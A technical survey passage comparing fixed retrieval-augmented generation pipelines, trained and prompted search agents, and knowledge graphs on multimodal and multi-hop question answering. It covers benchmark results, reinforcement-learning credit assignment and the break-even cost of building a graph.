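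The E-VQA results from mKG-RAG are the best evidence for using a knowledge graph, since selecting entities and relations seems to have removed irrelevant parts of long articles. But Ma and colleagues reduced the same problem with a list of article titles and an ordinary text reranker, without extracting a graph from every document. For a collection without a ready-made graph, a developer would do better to improve recognition first, for example by letting the model choose among candidate names.

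## Fixed pipelines and agents that plan their own searches

mKG-RAG has no step that breaks a question into parts or searches again. A designer could build such a step into the pipeline so that it runs for every question, or let a model decide when to take it. Letting the model decide turns the pipeline into a retrieval agent.

### Who chooses the steps

Tang and colleagues call a system a heuristic pipeline if its designer fixes the order of the steps in advance, and a retrieval agent if the model chooses the order as it works. The number of searches doesn't matter, so a program that always searches three times is still a pipeline.

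Several common designs fall in between. The named examples come from the same survey.

| Design | What the designer fixes | What the system chooses for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Every step | Nothing |
| Router, such as Adaptive-RAG | A few complete routes | Which route to take: no search, one search or several rounds |
| Fixed loop, such as IRCoT | The alternation of searching and reasoning | The wording of the next query, taken from the reasoning so far |
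| Self-checking, such as Self-RAG | The order of the remaining steps | Whether to search, and whether the results are any use |
| Retrieval agent | The tools and the search budget | Whether to search, where, with what query, and when to stop |

A system's name doesn't reliably show where it belongs in this table. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes five "agents" that answer questions about Korean policy reports. One plans up to four searches, and the others retrieve, select a draft, write the answer and check it, always in that order. The later agents can't start another search, whatever they find, so MARO is a pipeline by the survey's definition.

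### The agent's loop

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, set out a simple version of the loop:

1. The model reads the question and everything found so far, and reasons about it in writing.
2. It writes either a search query or a final answer, with markers that show which it is.
3. If it wrote a query, a program runs the search and adds the results to the text.
4. If it wrote neither, the program adds a sentence saying that the action was wrong and that the model should rethink.
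5. The loop repeats until the model answers or has used up its allowance of actions.

An agent could split the Arden Optics question like this:

| Round | Query | Likely top results | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who founded Arden Optics? | P1, P2 | The founder is Mira Holt |
| 2 | Where was Mira Holt born? | P3, P5 | She was born in Tromsø, and her brother in Oslo |
| 3 | None | None | It has enough to answer |

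The second query names Mira Holt, so the retriever that ranked P3 last for the original question can now find it easily. The agent still has to read the results carefully, because P5 matches the second query almost as well. A mistake in the first round would also carry over. For example, if the model mistook Jon Holt for the founder, the second search would lead it to Oslo.

A pipeline with two built-in searches could also answer this question. But it would search twice even when someone asked only who founded the company, and it would stop too early on a question that needed three facts.

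### OmniSearch and Dyn-VQA

*Benchmarking Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation with Dynamic VQA Dataset* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used questions about images to make an early and influential case for agents. It identified two faults in fixed pipelines.

The first fault is that the queries do not adapt to what the search finds. If someone shows the system a picture of the actor Cillian Murphy and asks for his latest film, the search returns several films, but the pipeline cannot search again to find out which is the most recent. The second fault is that one query often asks for several things at once. Given a picture of the actors Ling Jia and Teng Shen and the question "Which one of them grossed more?", a pipeline joins the names and the question into a single query. The results may be loosely about both actors but give no box-office figures for either.

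Existing benchmarks rarely exposed these faults, because most of their questions asked for one property of a pictured object. Such questions can be answered in two fixed steps, identifying the object and looking it up. Li and colleagues therefore had AI researchers write Dyn-VQA, a set of 1,452 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English. Of these, 385 have fast-changing answers, 387 need more than two reasoning steps, and 865 need visual knowledge beyond the picture supplied, with some questions in more than one group.

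The OmniSearch agent plans one sub-question at a time and chooses a web search, an image search using words or an image search using the picture. Either the planner or a second model answers the sub-question from the results. The planner can then rephrase the sub-question, check the answer, move on to the next part or finish.

The score measures how many words a response shares with the reference answer, not the percentage of correct answers. Humans with access to search scored 55.1.

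| Method | GPT-4V | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| One search with the picture | 35.9 | 20.2 |
| One search with the question | 32.6 | 22.6 |
| Best fixed pipeline, which adds a caption to the question | 37.2 | 27.2 |
| OmniSearch agent | 50.0 | 41.2 |
| One search with an ideal query written by a person | 54.5 | 46.4 |

The agent beat the best pipeline by 13 to 14 points with both models. With GPT-4V, the cost per question rose from about 1.9 to 4.5 US cents.

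GPT-4V raised the score more, and cost less, when it planned the searches than when it answered the sub-questions. With GPT-4V planning and the much smaller Qwen model answering, the score was 46.1 at 2.4 cents. With the roles reversed, it was 43.2 at 3.3 cents. Using Qwen for both scored 41.2 at 0.3 cents, beating the GPT-4V pipeline for about a sixth of the price. That version of Qwen had learned to plan from examples that GPT-4V generated, so part of its ability came from the larger model.

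### What the ideal query implies

Every Dyn-VQA question comes with an ideal query that keeps only the last step of the question. For the Arden Optics question, it would be "Where was Mira Holt born?" With GPT-4V, one search with such a query scored 17.4 points more than the best pipeline, while the agent gained 12.9 points, about three quarters as much.

Much of the agent's advantage may therefore come from writing better queries rather than from searching many times. The results by question type support this. The agent beat the best pipeline by about 13 points on questions with one or two steps and by about 12 on longer ones. If long chains of searches produced the gain, it should have been larger on the longer questions.

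However, the comparison does not show that a pipeline could get the same gain by rewording the question. The person who wrote the ideal query had already recognised the subject of the picture, worked through the earlier steps and noted which kind of search was needed, which is work the agent has to do with its early searches.

The choice between a fixed pipeline and an agent depends on how predictable those early steps are. If nearly every user photographs a product and asks for one fact about it, a pipeline with a good recognition step and a query rewriter might do almost as well as an agent. Li and colleagues did not test such a pipeline. Theirs joined a caption to the question, and captions often don't name what the picture shows.

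### Searching too much, or when no search is needed

The GPT-4V agent sometimes found the fact it needed but kept searching to confirm it, then lost the right answer among the extra results. Li and colleagues noticed this over-retrieval in the transport category, where the cheaper Qwen agent scored higher. The category has only ten questions, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But the mechanism is plausible, because each needless search can add distracting passages to the prompt.

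*CogPlanner* (Yu, Yang and Chen, 2025) lets its planner choose not to search. In each of up to three rounds, the planner rewrites or splits the query and chooses text search, image search or no search. The researchers tested it on 401 questions, many about screenshots. The table gives results for GPT-4o. Precision is the share of the response's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the response.

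| Method | One step: precision | One step: recall | More than two steps: precision | More than two steps: recall | All: precision | All: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 33.5 | 37.4 | 16.2 | 24.7 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| Always one image search | 31.7 | 23.1 | 17.9 | 30.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 |
| Always one text search | 22.7 | 15.6 | 15.7 | 17.1 | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| CogPlanner, rewriting before choosing | 32.9 | 33.5 | 28.0 | 33.4 | 36.2 | 40.5 |

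Always searching did worse overall than never searching. A short question about a screenshot makes a poor web query, and the results misled the model. CogPlanner did much better on questions with more than two steps, but on one-step questions it did slightly worse than GPT-4o alone.

These results may overstate CogPlanner's advantage. The annotators wrote the reference answers after reviewing the searches and responses GPT-4o produced when it ran the CogPlanner process on the questions. The fixed methods also made only one search, with the raw question or picture, so they were weaker than the two-step pipelines in the OmniSearch study. CogPlanner added only 10% to 22% to the number of tokens, depending on the planning model and the order of its decisions.

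In *Reason Before You Retrieve*, Yang, Simon and colleagues (2026) moved more of the planning ahead of the first search. Their system, MM-R2, first states what the question asks for, which object in the picture it concerns, and any constraints on the answer. If the question is about the closest parent taxonomy of a pictured plant, for example, the answer must be one level up in the biological classification. The agent then chooses one or more topics from a map of about 6 million Wikipedia passages, sorted in advance by similarity, and searches only those topics.

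On InfoSeek, the researchers reported the following accuracy as they added parts of the system:

| Parts included | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| Choice of topic | 30.2% |
| Choice of topic and stated intent | 38.7% |
| Both, with the agent's loop | 54.3% |

The loop appears to have contributed most, but probably not because the agent searched repeatedly. Only 22,000 of the 900,000 examples that the researchers generated to train the agent contained more than one search. Without training, the model scored 11.2% when it searched the topic map, half of what it scored from memory. Training on the examples raised this to 53.8%, and a short round of reinforcement learning added another 0.5 points. The untrained model evidently could not use the search tool properly, so a comparison between an agent and a pipeline can depend heavily on how well the model has learned to search.

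### A comparison part by part

The studies above compared their agents with simple pipelines. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) added a router that decided whether to search, a rewriter that turned the question into a hypothetical answer, and a reranker to its pipeline. The agent could only search or answer, and it could search repeatedly up to a limit. The researchers tested each part separately on text, using financial questions, a grammar forum, fact-checking and Natural Questions.

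The test of the decision to search mixed suitable questions with an equal number of off-topic ones. The F1 score combines the share of suitable questions that triggered a search with the share of searches that were for suitable questions. The other scores are NDCG@10, which measures ranking quality.

| Part | Data | Plain retrieval | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | Finance | 66.7 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
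| | Grammar forum | 66.7 | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| | Fact-checking | 66.7 | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Rewriting the query | Finance | 45.3 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| | Grammar forum | 45.8 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| | Fact-checking | 66.2 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| | Natural Questions | 43.7 | 43.9 | 51.7 |
| Selecting documents | Finance | 45.0 | 51.0 | 43.4 |
| | Grammar forum | 46.0 | 48.0 | 44.4 |

**Deciding whether to search.** The agent was almost perfect at deciding whether to search when the subject was clearly defined, and unlike the router it needed no example questions. On fact-checking, it searched for only 49.3% of the claims that required it, probably because it relied too much on its own knowledge. The scores imply that about 94% of the searches it made were appropriate, although the researchers write that it often searched when it should not have. Agents can therefore search too little as well as too much.

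The agent's rewritten queries beat the fixed pipeline's by 2.8 points on average, but most of that lead came from Natural Questions. On the finance and grammar data, both kinds of rewriting did worse than using the original question.

The pipeline's reranker was clearly better at selecting documents than the agent, which did worse than plain retrieval. The agent could have searched again after poor results, but it did so only 10% of the time, and about half of the documents it then received were the same as before. This is a weakness of the particular agent, since a designer can put a reranker behind an agent's search tool, as Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend.

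Larger models improved both systems at about the same rate. The fixed pipeline gave slightly better final answers to the financial questions with three of the four Qwen3 models. With the largest, which has 32 billion parameters, a judge model accepted 95.5% of the pipeline's answers and 91.8% of the agent's. The agent did better only with the smallest model, with 58.4% of its answers accepted against 51.4% of the pipeline's.

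On average, the agent used 2.7 times as many input tokens as the pipeline on the financial questions and 3.6 times as many on the grammar forum. The paper's warning that agents cost up to 3.6 times more comes from the second figure. The difference in price would usually be smaller, because the agent used only 1.7 to 1.8 times as many output tokens, and with GPT-4.1-nano it wrote slightly less than the pipeline. The agent took about 1.5 times as long to answer.

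An agent's main advantage is that it can build a second search on the results of the first. The questions in this study seldom require that, because the average question has between 1.2 and 2.6 relevant documents. The study is good evidence that an agent is a poor replacement for a well-built pipeline on simple questions, but much weaker evidence about questions like the Arden Optics one.

### Training a model to search

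Early agents relied on instructions in the prompt. Jin and colleagues instead trained Search-R1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. *ReSearch* (2025), published the same month, used a similar approach. Neither method gave the model example searches to imitate.

In one version of the method, the model makes several attempts at each question, with real searches. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Training then compares each attempt with the others:

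$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *R*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage *A*ᵢ makes everything the model wrote in that attempt, including its queries, more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The calculation skips the retrieved passages, because the model didn't write them and should not learn to imitate them.

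Jin and colleagues report that the trained 7-billion-parameter model beat a range of RAG baselines by 41%, and the 3-billion-parameter one by 20%. These are relative improvements, averaged over seven sets of questions.

In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (October 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues repeated Search-R1's training and found that the model had learned to answer more questions from its parameters. On Bamboogle, a small set of two-hop questions, it gave more correct answers than the untrained model, but the share of correct answers supported by the search results fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. On MuSiQue, that share fell from 88.3% to 71.8%.

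This can happen because the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the Arden Optics question. Two find P3, but one of them confuses the siblings and answers "Oslo". The other two never find P3, but one of them guesses the right answer, "Tromsø". Half the attempts are right, so each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages of the two attempts that found P3 cancel out, so training does not, on balance, make the model more likely to look for it.

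Liu and colleagues prove the general case. If a fraction *p* of the *n* attempts found the answer, and these attempts were right more often than the rest by Δ, then

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{found}}A_i=\frac{n\,p\,(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\Delta$$

In the example, Δ is zero, so the sum is also zero. A model that guesses well or reads badly has a small Δ and so learns little about searching. In the researchers' Search-R1 run, 38% to 51% of the text in searches that led to the answer came from attempts whose final answer was wrong, and training discouraged those searches.

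Their remedy gives separate credit for searching and answering. If the search found the answer but the model got it wrong, training penalizes the search less and the answer more. If the model answered correctly without finding evidence that was available, it gets less credit. The correction changes each advantage by at most 10%. The table gives averages over seven question sets.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, exact match | Qwen2.5-3B, correct answers with support | Qwen3-30B-A3B, exact match |
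|---|---|---|---|
| None, but with search | 14.0% | 75.0% | 35.8% |
| Search-R1 | 37.4% | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Separate credit | 43.1% | 93.4% | 52.6% |

On average, Search-R1 did not reduce the share of supported answers, so the collapse on Bamboogle was an extreme case. Assigning credit separately improved both accuracy and support.

Exact match exaggerates how much the small model learned about searching. The researchers also used a lenient measure that accepts any response containing the reference answer. By that measure, Search-R1 raised accuracy only from about 32% to 39%, calculated from the reported shares. A large part of the jump in the exact-match score from 14.0% therefore came from learning to give short answers in the expected form.

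"Support" here means only that the answer's words appeared in a search result, and short answers often appear in unrelated passages. The method also needs reference answers that a program can look for in the results, so it suits trivia questions better than requests for reports.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compares what different attempts at a question retrieved at the same step, and adds the resulting credit directly instead of scaling it by the final reward. Other methods described by Tang and colleagues label every decision to search. DeepRAG tries out branches of possible searches in advance, but has no labels for decisions outside those branches. HiPRAG uses another model to judge whether each search was necessary, and that model can be wrong. There is still no reliable signal for each step that takes little computation to produce.

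### Controlling the cost of each question

Simple questions gain little from an agent, so a system can save money by deciding how much work each question needs. Tang and colleagues describe three ways to decide: watching for signs of uncertainty while the model writes, training a separate router, or asking the model itself. Models judge their own knowledge poorly, a router may need retraining when the documents change, and asking the model takes an extra call, which costs more than it saves if it only avoids one keyword search.

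The possible savings are still large. In Adaptive-RAG, answering took 0.35 seconds without retrieval, 3.08 seconds with one search and 27.18 seconds with several rounds. Its router sent 9%, 53% and 38% of questions to these routes, which gives an average of about 12 seconds:

$$0.09\times0.35+0.53\times3.08+0.38\times27.18\approx 12.0$$

That is less than half the time of sending every question through several rounds. Avoiding unnecessary rounds can also improve accuracy. On questions that needed only one search, using several rounds took nine times as long and lowered F1 by 3.7 points.

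### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers still test most search agents on HotpotQA, MuSiQue, Natural Questions and a few similar datasets. Tang and colleagues point out that the evidence for each question is usually a sentence or two, and that the document collection never changes. These tests measure how well an agent finds and combines a few passages, but not whether it would notice that an earlier answer is out of date. A final score also does not show how often the agent searched or whether it stopped at the right time. BrowseComp-Plus, a newer benchmark, fixes the collection and the supporting documents so that researchers can test the retriever and the agent's decisions separately.

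The MARO study shows how much the method of scoring can matter. Khoeurn and colleagues compared their five-stage system with plain RAG on 100 questions, ten of them unanswerable, and scored each answer from 0 to 2. MARO's answers were more complete, by 0.226 points with a 95% interval of 0.115 to 0.344. Whether they were more correct depended on the test:

| Test | MARO's lead in correctness | 95% interval |
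|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the system's working | 0.060 | −0.080 to 0.200 |
| Judge sees only the answer | −0.010 | −0.157 to 0.130 |
| Different model writes the answers | −0.118 | −0.283 to 0.047 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. MARO made at least 3.4 times as many model calls as plain RAG. Two simplified versions without planning, selection or checking had a similar advantage in completeness, so those stages added little measurable benefit.

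Plain RAG declined all ten unanswerable questions, but also 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. MARO almost never declined an answerable question. On the unanswerable ones, it usually admitted a gap and then supplied figures for something related, and it never clearly declined. In an audit of 20 MARO answers that were more complete than plain RAG's, 14 contained at least one claim that the retrieved passages contradicted or did not support.

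Repeating the experiment changed the result as well. MARO's lead in correctness was 0.150 in the first run, 0.000 in the second and 0.030 in the third. In the first run, MARO combined two reports to answer a question about trucks' share of a province's vehicles and of its fine-dust emissions, and got full marks. In the third, it scored zero on the same question. The OmniSearch and CogPlanner studies give one score per system, without a range. OmniSearch's 13-point lead is probably too large to be due to chance in a single run, but a lead of two or three points in such a test may disappear in a second run.

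## Whether search agents make graphs unnecessary

An agent that has read P1 can search for "Mira Holt" by name and find P3. A knowledge graph stores the same connection as an edge, but someone has to build the graph first. *You Don't Need Pre-built Graphs for RAG* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a waste of money because extraction is expensive, the graph becomes outdated when the documents change, and its links may not be the ones needed to answer a question.

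The opposing view is that an agent must rediscover every connection for every question, and can write a bad query or misread a result each time. Explicit links in a graph should make the search shorter and more reliable.

### The RAGSearch benchmark

*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, April 2026) tests the two positions most directly. Its test, RAGSearch, connected search agents to either an ordinary embedding search or one of five graph methods: Microsoft GraphRAG, RAPTOR, HippoRAG 2, LinearRAG and HyperGraphRAG, whose edges can join more than two entities. The questions came from three mostly single-fact sets and three multi-hop sets.

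Two of the agents rely on prompting alone to search. Search-o1 searches when its reasoning requires information it lacks, then condenses what it finds. GraphSearch, which can search plain text despite its name, splits the question into parts and searches again if the evidence looks insufficient. The other two, Search-R1 for text and Graph-R1 for graphs, were trained to search using reinforcement learning on questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

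The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on the multi-hop sets. Scores are the percentage of responses that contain the reference answer, and "graph" means the best of the five methods on each set.

| Agent | Text, average | Graph, average | Gap on HotpotQA | Gap on 2WikiMultiHopQA | Gap on MuSiQue | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, single search | 25.2 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.2 |
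| Search-o1, prompted | 25.3 | 46.9 | 9.0 | 35.9 | 19.8 | 21.6 |
| GraphSearch, prompted | 33.0 | 64.6 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 41.9 | 31.6 |
| Search-R1 and Graph-R1, trained | 27.9 | 53.5 | 17.7 | 32.7 | 26.4 | 25.6 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that agents partly make up for the missing structure, particularly when trained, and that graphs keep an advantage on complex questions. The table gives little support for the first claim. The gap averages 26.3 points across the three kinds of agent, compared with 27.2 without an agent. With every agent, it shrank on HotpotQA and grew on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It was also larger with the trained agents than with Search-o1, which is only prompted. On MuSiQue, text retrieval scored 21.0 with a single search and no more than 14.4 with any agent.

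The scoring rule affects these results because a long response has more chances to contain the answer. GraphSearch has the highest scores in the table, but its F1 on HotpotQA was about 6 with either kind of retrieval. Measured by F1, Search-o1 reduced the gap on HotpotQA from 13.6 points to 2.5, but the gap on MuSiQue grew from 12.1 to 19.6.

A more serious problem is that the text and graph methods searched different collections. Text retrieval searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with about 21 million passages. The researchers built the graphs only from the passages supplied with the questions, so the graph methods had far fewer wrong passages to reject. In the single-pass comparison in *R²Adapter*, HippoRAG 2 led a strong embedding search by only 0.9 to 10.4 points on these three sets. Much of the 27-point gap in RAGSearch therefore probably comes from the smaller collection rather than the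 graph.

The evidence on stability has the same problem. On HotpotQA, Search-o1's score varied by about 1.0 point with text and 0.2 with HippoRAG 2, and the trained agents showed a similar difference. Scores were more consistent with the graph, but a smaller collection could produce that improvement too. The agents ran only slightly fewer searches with the graph. Search-o1 averaged 2.20 searches per question with text and 2.03 with HippoRAG 2, and the trained agents averaged 1.82 and 1.71.

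Building the graphs took 0.7 to 1.7 hours per million document tokens. Model calls cost $13.19 per million document tokens for Microsoft GraphRAG, $2.85 for HippoRAG 2 and nothing for LinearRAG, which extracts entities without a large language model.

### Agents and graphs on the same documents

*A-RAG* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by giving every method the same documents. Its agent is prompted, not trained, and has tools for keyword search, embedding search and reading a whole passage. The two search tools return only the matching sentences, so the agent can decide which passages to read in full. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model accepted.

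| System | GPT-4o-mini: MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | GPT-5-mini: MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single text search | 38.6 | 74.5 | 42.6 | 52.8 | 81.2 | 50.2 |
| HippoRAG 2, single search | 40.6 | 80.7 | 64.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 | 82.0 |
| Agent with embedding search only | 43.8 | 76.6 | 52.3 | 66.2 | 90.8 | 70.6 |
| Agent with all three tools | 46.1 | 77.1 | 60.2 | 74.1 | 94.5 | 89.7 |

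The graph did better than the agent on two of the three sets with GPT-4o-mini, but the agent with all three tools did best on every set with GPT-5-mini. An agent can apparently replace a graph only if its model is good enough at searching. This may also explain why the 7-billion-parameter agents in RAGSearch gained so little from text search.

Du and colleagues did not give their agent a graph, so their results don't show whether one would have helped. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) provides some evidence. Its graph agent scored up to 5.1 points higher than a model given all the data at once, but only 0.3 to 1.9 points higher than a search agent. Most of the benefit came from reading selectively, not from the links. However, the whole collection fitted into a 17,000-token prompt, and links could matter more in a larger collection.

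Links did worse in a test on a library of skills, stored instructions that an agent can look up. *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) compared adding a result's neighbours in the graph with taking more search results, up to six candidates in all. In the 58 cases where the first result was wrong, taking more search results supplied the right skill 48.3% of the time, while adding neighbours did so 25.9% of the time. A language model had written 1,421 of the graph's links, and these worked no better than links based on embedding similarity, which cost nothing to make.

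### Searching files by keyword

Some agents use no index. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, gave prompted agents a folder of documents and ordinary command-line tools, such as grep, which finds every line that contains a given string. For the Arden Optics question, searching for lines with both "Mira Holt" and "born" would return P3 and P5. The shared name links the passages as the graph's edge would, provided that both use the same form of it. If P3 called her "M. Holt", the search would miss it, but a search of a graph that had merged the two names would still find it.

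On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% correctly with embedding search and 80.0% with file search. The total cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The two agents also ran in different software, which may account for part of the gain. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4 nano, an agent that could only read files and search them with grep scored 61%, while one using embedding search scored 45% with about the same number of tool calls.

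File search outscored embedding search despite finding fewer of the supporting documents, because the model could search within a document for an exact detail and use what it found in the next query. With unrestricted command-line tools, GPT-5.4 nano scored 73% although it came across only 28% of the supporting documents, while embedding search found 57% of them.

This method works less well on large collections. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection from 100,000 to 200,000 documents, accuracy fell by 13.6 points and the average number of tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. DR-DCI, one of the systems tested in *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026), therefore uses ordinary retrieval to copy promising documents into a workspace and searches only there.

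Training can also help. Salemi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *GrepSeek*, trained a small model to search 21 million Wikipedia passages with shell commands. It beat the best competing system by an average of 5.7% in relative terms across eight question sets. The researchers had to add a word index to reduce the time per search from 5.39 to 0.07 seconds. Building the index took 21 minutes, which is still far less work than extracting a graph.

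*Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) also found that grep beat embedding search in four agent programs tested on 116 questions about past conversations. None of these studies compared file search with a graph, so they weaken the case for graphs only indirectly, by showing how much an agent can do with simple tools.

### Graphs built when the question arrives

Chen and colleagues propose a compromise called LogicRAG, which makes a graph of the question instead of the documents. A language model splits the question into sub-questions and draws an arrow from each one to those that depend on its answer. The Arden Optics question would become "Who founded Arden Optics?" with an arrow to "Where was that person born?" The program then works through them in order:

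1. It merges sub-questions that are at the same stage into one query.
2. It searches ordinary text passages and adds a summary of the results to a running set of notes.
3. It removes the finished sub-questions, so the model can't keep asking nearly the same thing.
4. If the results are insufficient, the model can add new sub-questions.

With GPT-4o-mini, a judge accepted 62.5% of LogicRAG's answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.1% of HippoRAG 2's. LogicRAG led by 4.9 points on MuSiQue and 0.7 on HotpotQA. The 2WikiMultiHopQA result probably overstates LogicRAG's advantage, because every system used a small, weak embedding model. Du and colleagues used a newer embedding model and reported 64.7% for HippoRAG 2 with the same language model.

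LogicRAG used fewer tokens per question than HippoRAG 2 (1,778 against 2,809) but took longer to answer (9.8 seconds against 5.9). It also discards its plan after each question, so it repeats the work for similar questions, such as those about founders' birthplaces.

### Agents that walk a graph

An agent can also use a graph as one of its tools, as INSES does. *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval* (2026) introduces ARK, which also takes this approach. ARK prompts a model without training it. At each step, the model chooses between searching the whole graph by keyword and looking at one node's neighbours. It can return to the wider search when a path turns up nothing useful.

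*CARA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ARK on three existing graphs, of Amazon products, academic papers and biomedicine. ARK ranked a correct entity first for 80.1% of the questions about papers, compared with 25.9% for a single BM25 search. The figures were 58.6% and 12.7% in biomedicine, and 59.0% and 45.3% for products, where fewer questions depend on relations. An agent that could search repeatedly but not follow links would also beat a single search, so the comparison does not show how much the links help.

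CARA, published in October 2026, adds a different way of choosing evidence. Whenever the agent looks at a node's neighbours, a language model gives each one three scores from 0 to 1. Consequentiality (*c*) measures whether adding the evidence would help answer the question, and essentiality (*e*) measures whether leaving it out would lose something important. Path consistency (*p*) measures whether the step fits the path so far. The total for a neighbour *u* is

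$$S(u)=\alpha\big[\lambda c+(1-\lambda)e\big]+(1-\alpha)p$$

The best results came with α and λ both at 0.5, so essentiality makes up only a quarter of the total. The model also estimates the effect of removing evidence, instead of removing it and answering again.

This approach deals with redundancy more directly than similarity does. If P1 is already on the path, P2 adds nothing and leaving it out would lose nothing, so it should score low on both *c* and *e*. P3 should score high despite its low similarity to the question. However, the model assesses each candidate independently, so if P1 and P2 were candidates at the same time, both could score high.

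CARA's gains over ARK were modest. It ranked a correct entity first for 84.9% of questions about papers, 62.4% about products and 59.5% in biomedicine. Removing only the scoring step lowered performance by 1.4 to 4.6 points. In biomedicine, the share of claims in the answers that the evidence supported rose from 80.5% to 86.1%. CARA examined about a fifth to a quarter fewer nodes than ARK, but the extra scoring increased the time per question in biomedicine from 141 to 276 seconds. Liu and colleagues did not test the scoring on text passages, although it does not inherently require a graph.

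### When a graph pays for itself

If a graph costs *B* to build and saves *s* on each question compared with the alternative, it pays for itself after *N* questions:

$$N=\frac{B}{s}$$

Few studies report both costs for the same system, though Zhang and colleagues try to fill this gap. The table combines the available figures. It prices only the tokens of retrieved material, using the $2.50 per million that *RAGU* (2026) quotes for GPT-4o input. It also treats one euro as one dollar. The build cost for MuSiQue is the RAGSearch rate for HippoRAG 2 applied to the dataset's usual collection, which has about 1.27 million tokens according to *The Commercial Tax* (2026).

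| Graph | Alternative | Build cost | Tokens saved per question | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples about cultural topics | Single text search | €72.26 | 1,940 | About 14,900 |
| HippoRAG 2 on MuSiQue | Agent with embedding search only | $3.62 | 50,949 | 28 |
| HippoRAG 2 on MuSiQue | Agent with all three tools | $3.62 | 252 | About 5,700 |
| HippoRAG 2 on HotpotQA | Agent with all three tools | Not needed | −2,643 | Never |
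| HippoRAG 2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA | LogicRAG | Not needed | −1,031 | Never |

The first row uses the costs from *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, and leaves out almost three hours of training for the component that reads the graph. The next three use the token counts from Du and colleagues. On MuSiQue, the graph saves as many tokens as it took to build almost at once when compared with an agent that reads every passage it finds, but takes 200 times as long to do so when compared with one that reads matching sentences first. Improving the agent's tools may therefore save more than building a graph.

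An agent usually resends its earlier results to the model at every step. The token counts in the table leave this out, so a graph that replaces an agent may save more than it shows. But replacing the agent may also make the answers worse. With GPT-5-mini, HippoRAG 2 scored 12 points below the agent with all three tools on MuSiQue.

The cost of building a graph also varies widely. *RAGU* puts it at about $0.10 per document for Microsoft GraphRAG with GPT-4o and $0.001 for other graph systems running on rented hardware. For 100,000 documents, that is $10,000 versus $100. *The Commercial Tax* scales up from a small collection to estimate that Microsoft GraphRAG would cost $428,000 or $4.6 million for a terabyte of text, depending on its configuration.

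*UniGFM-RAG* (2026) needed about 4.8 million tokens to build a graph of 1,000 documents. If such a graph saved 1,940 tokens per question, as in the first row of the table, it would break even in tokens after about 2,500 questions for every 1,000 documents. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because it ignores price, and some of the tokens used to build the graph are output tokens, which providers usually charge more for.

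*Position* (2026) reports that most graph systems need a full rebuild even for minor updates, which takes about 4.7 hours per million tokens. A graph of a changing collection is then worth building only if users ask more than *N* questions between rebuilds. Systems that update the graph in place avoid most of this work, and one of them, EraRAG, cut update time by 95%.

Whether a graph is worth its cost also depends on the kind of document. *RAGRouter-Bench* (2026) found that graph retrieval was more accurate than text retrieval on MuSiQue and cheaper, even including the cost of building the graph. On legal documents, the graph was expensive to build and produced prompts averaging 179,728 tokens, so there were no savings during retrieval to offset the construction cost.

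A graph that saves no tokens can still be worthwhile if it improves the answers. If it raises the share of correct answers by Δ, and each additional correct answer is worth *v*, the break-even becomes

$$N=\frac{B}{s+v\Delta}$$

Suppose a $10,000 graph saves nothing on tokens but gives one more correct answer per hundred questions, which is within the range for the graph agent above. The graph pays for itself after a million questions if a correct answer is worth $1, or after 10,000 questions if it is worth $100, as it might be in law or medicine. For a company that already maintains a graph for other reasons, *B* is close to zero, so it makes sense to let the agent use the graph.
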